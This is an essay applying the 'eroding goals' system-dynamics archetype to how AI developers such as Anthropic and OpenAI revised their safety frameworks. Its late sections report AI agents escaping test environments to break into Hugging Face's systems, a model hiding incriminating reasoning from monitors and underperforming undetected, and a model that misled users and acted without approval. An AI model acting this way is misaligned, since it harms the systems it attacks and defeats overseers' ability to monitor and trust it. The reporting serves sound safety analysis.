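# Eroding Goals and the Safety Standards of AI Developers

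## How a standard erodes when a gap can be closed in two ways

Eroding goals, or drifting goals, is a pattern in which an organisation that falls short of its own standard closes the gap by lowering the standard instead of improving its performance. The idea comes from system dynamics, which studies how feedback loops change organisations and economies over time. Practitioners call an arrangement of loops that recurs in unrelated places an archetype, and they have described this one in late deliveries, government budgets, potato factories and the American space programme. The pattern is also relevant to the companies that develop the most capable AI systems, because several of them have published the level of safety they intend to meet and have since changed what they published.

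Peter Senge, a management scholar at MIT, formally described the archetype in an appendix to *The Fifth Discipline* (1990), according to *Drifting Goals* (2016), an article by the modelling-software company isee systems. Barlas and Yasarcan, in *A Comprehensive Model of Goal Dynamics in Organizations*, credit Jay Forrester, the founder of system dynamics, with an earlier version of the idea in 1975: people base their beliefs about what they can achieve on what they have achieved so far, and those beliefs can come to outweigh the official goal. Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist, described the same pattern in a 1991 newspaper column and called it "drift to low performance". Her examples included the federal deficit and her own jogging, where her target fell from six miles to four, then two, then none.

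### The two loops

A balancing loop is a chain of cause and effect that acts to shrink a gap, as when a thermostat switches on the heating in a cold room. Kim and Lannon (1995), in *Systems Archetypes as Structural Pattern Templates*, draw eroding goals as two balancing loops that share a gap. In one loop, the gap prompts corrective action, such as retraining staff or replacing worn equipment, and performance rises after a delay. In the other, the gap creates pressure to lower the standard, and lowering it shrinks the gap at once.

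That difference in speed explains much of the erosion, but an organisation that lowers its standard also avoids the burdens of corrective action. *Introducing the Systems Archetypes*, an article in *The Systems Thinker*, a newsletter that Daniel Kim founded, lists these burdens. The organisation must spend time, money and attention on a remedy that may fail, and wait for results when few people have the patience. It must also admit that something is wrong, which starts an argument about whom to blame.

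The two loops also interfere with each other. People find the energy to solve a problem when they sense a gap, as Meadows put it, so anything that narrows the gap weakens the motive to act. Lowering the standard therefore both excuses the current shortfall and reduces the effort to fix it. For this reason, isee systems classifies eroding goals as a special case of "shifting the burden", an archetype in which a quick fix relieves the symptom and removes the pressure to find a lasting solution.

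### Why the drift goes unnoticed

A standard can erode unnoticed because people judge performance against the current standard. If both fall together, this year's gap looks much like last year's. This explains the erosion better than the usual illustration, a folk tale (untrue of real frogs) about a frog that leaps out of boiling water but stays in a pot that warms slowly.

The Systems Thinker's *Using "Drifting Goals" to Keep Your Eye on the Vision* describes how a standard eroded at Ore-Ida, an American maker of frozen potatoes. A cost-control campaign that began in 1979 led plant managers to speed up the production lines and change how they stored and cooked the potatoes, until the chunky insides of the company's Tater Tots had turned to mash. Nobody had decided to make a worse product, but for most of a decade the quality standard kept slipping to match actual quality. The company learned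 of the decline from Tater Tots sales, which fell between 1985 and 1987, and managers initially assumed that customers' eating habits had changed.

Kim and Lannon expect the goal to drift until a crisis forces the organisation to look. For a food company the crisis is lost revenue, but where the standard concerns safety, it may be the accident that the standard existed to prevent. Warning also comes late because, as Marais and Leveson point out in *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, accident rates do not jump as soon as an organisation relaxes its oversight. Inertia keeps the risk low for a while, so the reduced oversight appears sufficient. They cite NASA, which built one of the best safety programmes of its time after the Apollo launch pad fire of 1967. By the time the shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, the agency had come to regard shuttle flights as routine and had cut back its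 safety organisations.

Each time an organisation lowers a standard, it becomes easier to lower it again. Braun (2002), in *The System Archetypes*, argues that each downward adjustment further entrenches a lax attitude to goal setting in the organisation's culture, until managers set low targets to be sure of meeting them. Meadows adds that the decline is hard to stop once it has begun, because people no longer believe they can get back to the old level.

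The same structure can also raise a standard. An organisation that meets its standard may set a higher one, which reopens the gap and calls for more improvement. Continuous-improvement programmes in manufacturing do this deliberately. The Systems Thinker's *Drifting Goals* names three influences on a quality standard: competitors' quality, customers' expectations and internal pressures. Their relative strength determines whether the standard rises, falls or fluctuates. A standard based only on past performance is risky because it will rise and fall with performance.

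### A small model

Two equations are enough to show the mechanism. Call the standard G and performance S, so that the gap is x = G − S. In each period:

- S changes by ax − d
- G changes by −bx

Here a is the strength of corrective action, b is the readiness to lower the standard, and d is a steady pressure that lowers performance and so widens the gap. The numbers that follow are illustrative and do not describe any real organisation.

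In this example, G starts at 100 and S at 90, with a = 0.2 and d = 2. If the standard never moves (b = 0), the gap of 10 produces 2 points of improvement each period. This exactly offsets the pressure, so S stays at 90, below the standard but not getting worse.

With b = 0.05, the standard slips by half a point in the first period, to 99.5, and the gap narrows to 9.5. That gap produces only 1.9 points of improvement against a pressure of 2, so performance falls slightly in the second period. The standard moves down towards performance again, which further weakens corrective action. The gap eventually settles at 8, and from then on the standard and performance both fall by about 0.4 a period. The table gives the results after 50 periods, including two further runs in which corrective action is twice as strong.

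| Setting | Standard (G) | Performance (S) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed standard, a = 0.2 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Drifting standard, a = 0.2 | 79.6 | 71.6 | 8 |
| Fixed standard, a = 0.4 | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Drifting standard, a = 0.4 | 88.3 | 83.8 | 4.4 |

In both pairs, the drifting organisation has a smaller gap than the fixed one but performs worse, so a smaller gap can hide worse performance. The last row also shows that extra effort does not make up for a standard that moves. The drifting organisation has twice the corrective strength of the one that held its standard at 100, but still ends up below it.

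In the long run both levels fall by bd/(a + b) each period. More corrective action slows the decline but does not stop it as long as the willingness to give way, b, and the pressure, d, are both above zero. If d were zero from the start, the standard would slip by only 2 points and performance would rise to meet it at 98. If the pressure lasted for 50 periods and then stopped, the standard and performance would meet at 78 and stay there, because nothing in the equations raises the standard again.

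### What studies of real organisations add

Oliva and Sterman (2001) found something close to that last result in the best-grounded study of the subject, *Cutting corners and working overtime*. They built a formal model of service quality and fitted it to a consumer lending centre at a major British bank, using statistical estimation, interviews, observation and archival records. They found that temporary mismatches between staff capacity and demand permanently eroded the service standard and led to lost revenue.

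Bagodi and Mahanty (2021) tested the archetype more directly in *Drifting the goals archetype*, published in *Kybernetes*. They used a system dynamics model of a decision that managers faced in the Indian motorcycle and scooter industry to trace the consequences of different responses to a shortfall. Decision makers tended to lower the goal as a quick fix and did not see the harm in it. Managers who took other corrective action did better in the long run, even when their current performance was poor. This finding is consistent with the theory, but it rests on one case in one industry, and a model's results depend on the loops its builders put in. A model in which effort depends on the gap, like the one above, will almost automatically produce worse results when the goal is lowered. The study shows that the archetype can describe a real decision, but not how often organisations drift or how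 much they lose.

The modelling literature is divided on whether a standard should ever fall. Meadows advised people to "hold goals absolute". But Barlas and Yasarcan simulated an organisation that starts with a performance of 100 and has 200 days to improve, and the best result came from lowering the goal before raising it. With the goal fixed at 600, people stopped believing that they could reach it, performance stagnated, and they eventually gave up. With the goal fixed at 400, they succeeded. Performance reached about 500 in the same 200 days when managers started with a goal of 900, cut it until performance began to rise, and then raised it step by step.

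This is a serious objection to treating every reduction as erosion, but it applies only partly to safety. The simulated managers kept the goal a set margin above current performance and raised it again as soon as they could. They were also running an improvement programme, where a period of low goals does little harm, whereas low safety goals for a dangerous technology expose other people to the danger for as long as they last.

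Their model also separates the stated goal, which management announces, from the implicit goal, which people actually work towards. This distinction matters for any published standard, because in several runs the stated goal never changed while the implicit goal collapsed.

### From quality standards to AI safeguards

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require. For example, it might require certain protections against misuse and theft before release if tests show that a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are examples.

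The system dynamics literature was not written with AI developers in mind, so applying it to them is an interpretation. G is the level of safety that the developer says it will meet. S is how well the safeguards in place cover the dangers of its current models. Corrective action means strengthening the safeguards or delaying a release so that safety work can catch up. The pressure d comes from rising capability. Even if a developer keeps every safeguard, S falls when it builds a model that can do more harm than the last one, because protections that were adequate a year ago no longer are.

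In Marais and Leveson's general description of this situation, technological advances improve performance, better performance drives further advances, and understanding of the safety implications falls further behind as the pace quickens. If that holds for AI, d rises over time instead of staying at 2, and a drifting standard falls faster as time goes on. Unlike the bank and the potato factory, AI developers produce much of the pressure themselves. A developer can reduce d directly by slowing its work on capabilities, an option that a lending centre facing a rush of customers does not have.

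Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would easily discard responsible scaling policies, an early name for safety frameworks, once these became inconvenient. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, they reasoned that the investors and computing providers who pay for billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate commitments that reduce returns, so even a company founded for the sake of safety comes under pressure to maximise profit. In the model's terms, they were arguing that b is above zero for every developer that depends on outside capital, whatever its founders intend. The usual remedy is to anchor the standard externally, for example with a law or an independent audit.

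By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, had concluded that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The eroding-goals model would produce this pattern, since in it standards fall as pressure rises. But we would see the same facts if developers had learned that their early commitments were aimed at the wrong dangers and had corrected them.

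### Telling erosion from a justified revision

The two kinds of change look alike on paper, and organisations can easily describe one as the other. The literature has no formula for telling them apart, but it suggests what to look for.

The case for erosion needs evidence that the developer was missing its standard when it made the change, or was about to miss it. For example, a safeguard might have been behind schedule, or a model might have been close to a capability threshold without the required protections. A developer that comfortably meets its standard and then rewrites it may have made a mistake, but it has not closed a gap. Evidence of a gap can be hard to get. EleutherAI's *dynamical models of ai governability*, which models a race between oversight and AI capability, includes the possibility that people become less able to measure whether they are getting what they want as AI systems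 grow more complex. If a developer cannot measure S well, it can't be sure how large its gap is.

The next step is to check whether the safeguards or the requirement changed. The corrective loop worked if the safeguards improved until they met the old requirement, but not if the requirement was lowered to meet the safeguards. Comparing the wording of a policy is not enough, since a standard can fall while the text stays the same. Marais and Leveson give the example of the "eternally receding deadline", where the goal remains but the date for reaching it keeps slipping. They also warn about reorganisations. After the Challenger accident, NASA created a new safety office at headquarters and presented it as a major improvement, yet many of the old weaknesses were evident again after the loss of the shuttle Columbia.

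The reason for changing a standard matters most and is the easiest part to misrepresent. Braun accepts that a goal may deserve lowering because the original forecast was wrong, because someone made an error of judgement, or because of outside events that nobody could have predicted. For a safety framework, the reason should be a discovery about risk, such as that a feared capability does less harm than expected or that a cheaper safeguard protects equally well. That a safeguard is expensive, or that rivals do without it, is not evidence about how dangerous the model is. Rivals' conduct is still the harder case, because a developer can argue that its restraint achieves little if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model a month later. That may be right as strategy, but it doesn't make the developer's own model any safer, and a standard that follows the least careful competitor has no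 lower limit.

A final test is whether the developer lowers the standard again. A single reduction may correct a badly chosen standard. Repeated reductions are much harder to explain that way if each comes as the developer approaches a requirement it cannot meet, particularly if the standard does not rise again when the pressure eases. This test needs years of revisions, so any judgment of a developer's first change has to rest on the other evidence.

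## How AI developers rewrote their safety policies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research centre GovAI. Anthropic has revised the RSP eight times and logged the changes, which makes it the best example for tracking how a written standard changes over time.

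### The original promise and its early amendments

The first version of Anthropic's policy grouped the required safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. If the safeguards for the next level weren't ready in time, Anthropic would pause. Anthropic later described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

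Anthropic's policy had a narrow exception from the start. Williams and Freund quote the 2023 wording, which allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Version 2.0, in October 2024, turned this into a competitor clause, a provision that lets a developer relax its standard if rivals do not meet a similar one. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer would pass, "or be on track to imminently pass", one of its thresholds without equivalent protections, though it promised to press the US government for regulation if it did so. The clause was in a footnote and the promise to pause remained, but that promise now depended on what rivals did.

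Version 2.0 also relaxed some rules on testing. Anthropic (2026) reports in its online version history that it finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. The new policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic had also failed to design its tests in one area to show a required safety margin between current models and dangerous ones, and the new policy replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates. In both cases Anthropic missed a requirement and then loosened it, which is a very small case of eroding goals. Its reasons were sensible: rushing makes tests worse, and nobody could calculate the margin with confidence. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk.

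The amendment of May 2025 is harder to classify. Version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. The timing looks suspicious, because Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time that same month. Anthropic's stated reason was that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people getting hold of an unguarded model, which it considered more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. Whether this was erosion depends largely on whether Anthropic's security already met the old standard, which outsiders had no way to check.

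### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it believes the whole industry should do, and it moved the most demanding safeguards into the second group. In the July revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic writes of these recommendations, "We cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

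| Subject | Before version 3.0 | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release of potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards | A commitment to delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| Security against theft by states | A commitment covering more capable future models | A recommendation to the industry |
| AI that automates AI research | A written "affirmative case" for safety once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | One higher threshold, at which a "strong argument" for safety is only a recommendation |
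| ASL-3 safeguards | In force since May 2025 | Kept |

The ASL-3 safeguards are meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using Claude to make chemical or biological weapons. Automatic filters called classifiers screen what users type and what the model writes, and block dangerous material. Anthropic can exempt trusted users, such as vetted researchers. It also pays outsiders to look for ways around the filters, known as "jailbreaks", and protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. It has promised to maintain or improve these safeguards.

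Anthropic added two kinds of public document. In one, the Risk Report, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the overall risk from its released models and from some that it uses only internally, and explains why it believes the benefits justify that risk. It must also discuss whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry, so readers can see any gap even though Anthropic no longer promises to close it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report.

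The other addition is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public but non-binding safety goals. Anthropic comes close to naming the eroding goals archetype when it says it will try not to make the goals easier "simply because we are unable to achieve them". It has met some of them early so far, though it chooses the goals and assesses its own progress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October it completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months before the target date.

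Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy required outside review only when a Risk Report covered a model that had crossed the automated-research threshold and the report's public version omitted information readers needed to judge the risk. A separate annual third-party review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were safe.

Four smaller revisions followed between April and July 2026, strengthening some safeguards and weakening others. One gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Another requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in a Risk Report, but it also narrowed guaranteed access to the unredacted version from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. None restored the commitment to pause, though Anthropic clarified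 in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. In November it halted the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

### The case for giving up the promise

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) first defends the change by saying that the capability thresholds proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too limited to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the evidence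 was so uncertain that it persuaded few people.

Some of the later safeguards may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which has defined a series of security levels for AI developers and describes the highest, level 5, as "currently not possible". RAND expects that reaching it will require help from the national security community. RAND's assessment is good evidence about level 5, but the standard that version 3.0 turned into an industry recommendation is level 4. Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels to be easy to meet, but says it rejected that option because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

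The central argument is that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe. Society's risk depends on all developers together, so if one pauses while the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The careful developer also loses its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so the argument is a forecast. Williams and Freund suggest that a pause might instead have made the world safer, because it would have been a credible sign that the risks were serious and could have prompted others to act.

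They nevertheless came to view version 3.0 more favourably than they had at first. As they see it, Anthropic had three options if it could not meet its own requirements. It could pause and fall behind. It could invoke the competitor clause and proceed, which would tempt it to argue that the added risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment that nobody will follow. They were also less troubled than other critics by the loss of the pause commitment because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause.

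Barlas and Yasarcan distinguish stated goals from implicit ones, and in those terms this defence concedes that the two differed. If Anthropic was never going to pause, its implicit standard was already below the published one, and version 3.0 lowered the published one to match. That makes the policy more truthful. But a stated standard can also improve performance, and Anthropic says the need to comply with ASL-3 pushed it to develop better classifiers. Giving up a demanding promise removes some of that pressure, even if the company might have broken the promise.

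Williams and Freund also caution that a Risk Report admitting to a high risk will not provoke the same reaction as a broken promise, and that most of the new transparency still depends on Anthropic's own account. They think Anthropic could have made more commitments that do not depend on rivals, such as a minimum level of staffing for safety work or board approval before releasing the most capable models. They also worry that other companies will cite version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their policies without publishing more in return.

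People disagreed about how firmly the old policy had bound Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping to similar ones. He accepts that it was easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself. A commenter in the online discussion replied that the old text stated very clearly when Anthropic would pause. The commenter also thought the strategy had depended on governments turning such policies into law, which now seemed extremely unlikely. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treats the change as a question of trust and lists, among the abandoned commitments, a commitment not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

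The argument resumed in October 2026, when Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI listed nine criticisms of Anthropic, including one about version 3.0 of its safety policy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered in a long post on X on 21 October. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei agreed the company could have handled three of the nine matters better, but defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility. He also listed nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a cost to the business. *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him on one of these, holding back a model for four months, which he said had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

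Sacrifices like these are evidence that Anthropic does take corrective action, but they don't settle whether it should have lowered the written requirement. Amodei's broader argument is more relevant to that question. He calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic raises standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible, and he believes this works much better if the company is at the frontier. On that view, a safeguard that made Anthropic lose its place at the frontier would defeat its own purpose. Anthropic's standard can then be only as strict as its place at the frontier allows, and fast-moving rivals can lower that limit.

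### Whether version 3.0 was erosion

When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it had not breached the old version but was close to one of its thresholds. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing that threshold would have obliged Anthropic to publish an affirmative case for safety. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, so any shortfall here may have been small. Anthropic also said openly that it might be unable to meet the old policy's requirement for security against states. Lowering a requirement after anticipating a shortfall fits the eroding goals archetype, even though the existing safeguards stayed in place.

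The reasons for the changes are more mixed. Cost and competition are not evidence about danger, and ambiguous tests are usually grounds for more caution. The claim that one developer pausing alone would increase the total risk is about danger. If it is right, keeping the old promise to pause would have been a mistake, but nobody has been able to test the claim.

Later events also support both readings. The July revision narrowed the automated-research threshold. Anthropic now considers faster progress to cross it only if overall AI capabilities improve at twice the earlier rate. A large contribution from AI tools does not count if other factors slow progress enough to cancel it out. This change seemed to move the threshold out of reach. Yet *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold,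 based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A company trying to stay below the threshold would be unlikely to make that statement.

Supporters of version 3.0 can take the announcement as a success. Williams and Freund report the argument that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring a threshold crossed, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Such a declaration now requires less of Anthropic. At this threshold, it recommends roughly level 4 security for the industry, while its own plan is to research better security, monitor its internal AI development more closely and do more testing. Whether it must also delay depends on its competitors.

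### How competitor clauses let firms drift together

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, added its own competitor clause in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI attached four conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed.
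- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

The trigger is stricter than the one in Anthropic's 2024 clause because a rival must have released a system, not just be on course to build one.

Adding the clause did not lower any safeguard, and nothing suggests that OpenAI was missing its standard at the time. Until OpenAI uses the clause, there is therefore little evidence to which the tests for erosion can be applied. The same update removed persuasion, which includes the use of AI for political influence, from the framework and left it to other company rules. That narrowed the standard's scope, but OpenAI's reason was that it had adopted new criteria for which harms the framework should cover, such as whether they are severe and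 measurable.

When goals erode in the ordinary way, an organisation's standard drifts towards its own performance. A competitor clause is dangerous because it lets a firm's standard drift towards a competitor's performance. If several firms have such a clause, each firm's shortfall can give another firm a reason to relax its own standard.

Suppose that developers A and B each have a standard of 100, and that every new model falls 5 points short of its developer's standard because the safeguards have not kept up. The numbers are again only illustrative. B releases a model with safeguards at 95. A invokes its clause and lowers its standard to 96, one point more protective than B's model. A's next model reaches only 91, so B can lower its standard to 92. B's next model reaches 87, and A lowers its standard to 88. After three adjustments, A's standard is 88 and B's is 92, although each new standard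 was stricter than the safeguards on the rival's latest model.

A rule that a firm must stay ahead of its rival therefore does not stop the decline. OpenAI's condition about overall risk could stop it, but only if OpenAI measures the increase in risk from the starting point. If it compares each small step only with the one before, every step may pass. Public acknowledgement does not prevent the decline either, but it lets outsiders see it and object.

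Anthropic's version 3.0 reverses the direction of the clause. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy started from a high standard that Anthropic could lower if rivals did less, whereas the new one starts lower and rises if rivals do more or if Anthropic has a clear lead. If Anthropic is well ahead with a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes the lead is significant. It will also match its competitors' safety measures, and delay if necessary, when it has strong evidence that all those with comparable models can make such an argument, so this commitment lapses if it lacks that evidence for even one of them. Anthropic also promises a "significant effort" to match any single rival's better safeguard if the cost is similar, though it won't necessarily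 delay a model to do so.

### How far other developers have moved

The broadest evidence of a shared retreat comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey that five of the companies answered. The institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally", in some cases by making them depend on competitors. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Anthropic still received the highest overall grade, a C+, and the best mark for its framework.

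The details about Google DeepMind and Meta come from a single reviewer, who judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework and that Meta had also backslid. If the reviewer is right, both companies lowered a requirement. But a change in wording cannot show whether their safeguards were falling short at the time, so erosion remains unproven. Both companies also expanded their frameworks, though a framework can cover more risks while requiring the company to do less about them. The index credits Google DeepMind with adding manipulation, misalignment and the internal use of models, and Meta with a more detailed account of how it identifies risks.

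Four of the nine companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, had no published framework. This matters for any developer with a competitor clause, because a rival without safeguards is easy to imagine. The reviewers criticized every framework they examined for not requiring companies to apply it strictly when competitors do not follow similar practices. They expect this to lead to a race to the bottom.

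The institute's grades partly reflect its own views and those of its reviewers. According to Axios, it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share that concern. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, where Amodei's critic Nathan Calvin works. But the finding about Anthropic's pause commitment does not depend on those views, since Williams and Freund describe the same change and judge it more favorably.

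Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they support having the option to slow or pause frontier development, but neither has promised to do so first. According to the institute, the proposals would take effect only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under verifiable terms.

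## Testing, deadlines and pauses in practice

A developer can lower its standard without editing its policy, for instance by testing a model for less time or publishing the results late. Several companies did this in 2025. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work even though they had weakened their written promises to do so.

### Shorter tests and late documents

In April 2025, Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to check its newest models for dangerous capabilities. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, released in April 2025. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. OpenAI had not promised six months, and automated tests may well do in days what took people weeks.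 But one GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities came to light only two months into the work, and a one-week test might have missed them.

In 2023, Google and other companies made a voluntary commitment at the White House to publish safety reports for all significant new public releases. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but did not publish its model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits, until 16 April. TechCrunch reported Google's explanation in *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025). Google said that the release was "experimental", that it had already done the safety testing, and that the card would follow when the model became generally available. By that standard the card was early, since general availability came in June. But the public could use the model from March, so by calling the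 release experimental, Google could postpone the report without postponing the release.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, missed a date it had set itself. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months, which meant by 10 May. According to TechCrunch's *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (2025), the company let the date pass without acknowledging it. The finished framework is dated 20 August, more than three months late. This is a small instance of Marais and Leveson's receding deadline.

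This means that there was less evidence about the models' safeguards, or that outsiders had to wait for it, but it doesn't prove that the safeguards were weaker. A developer that tests briefly may also underestimate the gap and do less to close it, even if nobody has decided to lower the standard.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

During a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks, with safeguards deliberately lowered for the tests. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards it already used for customers would have prevented the break-in. If so, the company had adequate protections but had not applied them to its own research.

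On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold, the highest in its framework. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in and the Astra announcement led to several overlapping pauses, which OpenAI described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August and *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

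| Work affected | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Research runs in which advanced models could execute code or reach the internet | Stopped them straight after the break-in, then let them resume case by case |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, including some Astra training | Stopped it for two weeks |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security controls | Paused it from 7 August, with much of it still paused on 18 August |
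| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Held it back until 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still held them back on 1 September |

OpenAI never stopped development altogether and continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. But it did follow its written standard, the *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI also decided that the framework was not enough and added requirements to it.

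One of these was wider monitoring. OpenAI had focused on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. Under the new rules, detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is among the most serious, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and wrote that the tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

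OpenAI began releasing the model, as GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, 27 days after the first public warning. By then it had confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. It had also trained Astra to resist misuse. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face break-in, with the usual safeguards switched off. Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* that the first customers would be businesses.

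These are large improvements, though OpenAI measured them itself and its leadership decided that the results were good enough. OpenAI had extended its monitoring to far more of its work, but the monitoring was less dependable with Astra than with Sol. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, OpenAI reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors read, and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught.

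### The September pledges and a cancelled model

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of four leading developers endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September. At 10 a.m. Amodei published an essay arguing that developers needed to pace their work. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, agreed an hour later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 7 p.m. Altman also postponed OpenAI's stock market listing, saying the company had too much safety work to do.

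The endorsements set no dates or speeds. Berkowitz doubted that the four agreed on what "slow" meant and suggested that, with congressional elections 51 days away, they might be trying to avoid a crackdown on terms set by someone else. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour.

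Later that month OpenAI released two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna. The pledge was too loosely defined for this to count as breaking it. OpenAI then cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026), people had expected this model to be much better at working without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the BBC that it sometimes misled users about what it was doing or acted without approval (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI cancels launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after critical security issues*). The company's own summary was that "it didn't quite meet the bar" (Ha, 2026, *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns*).

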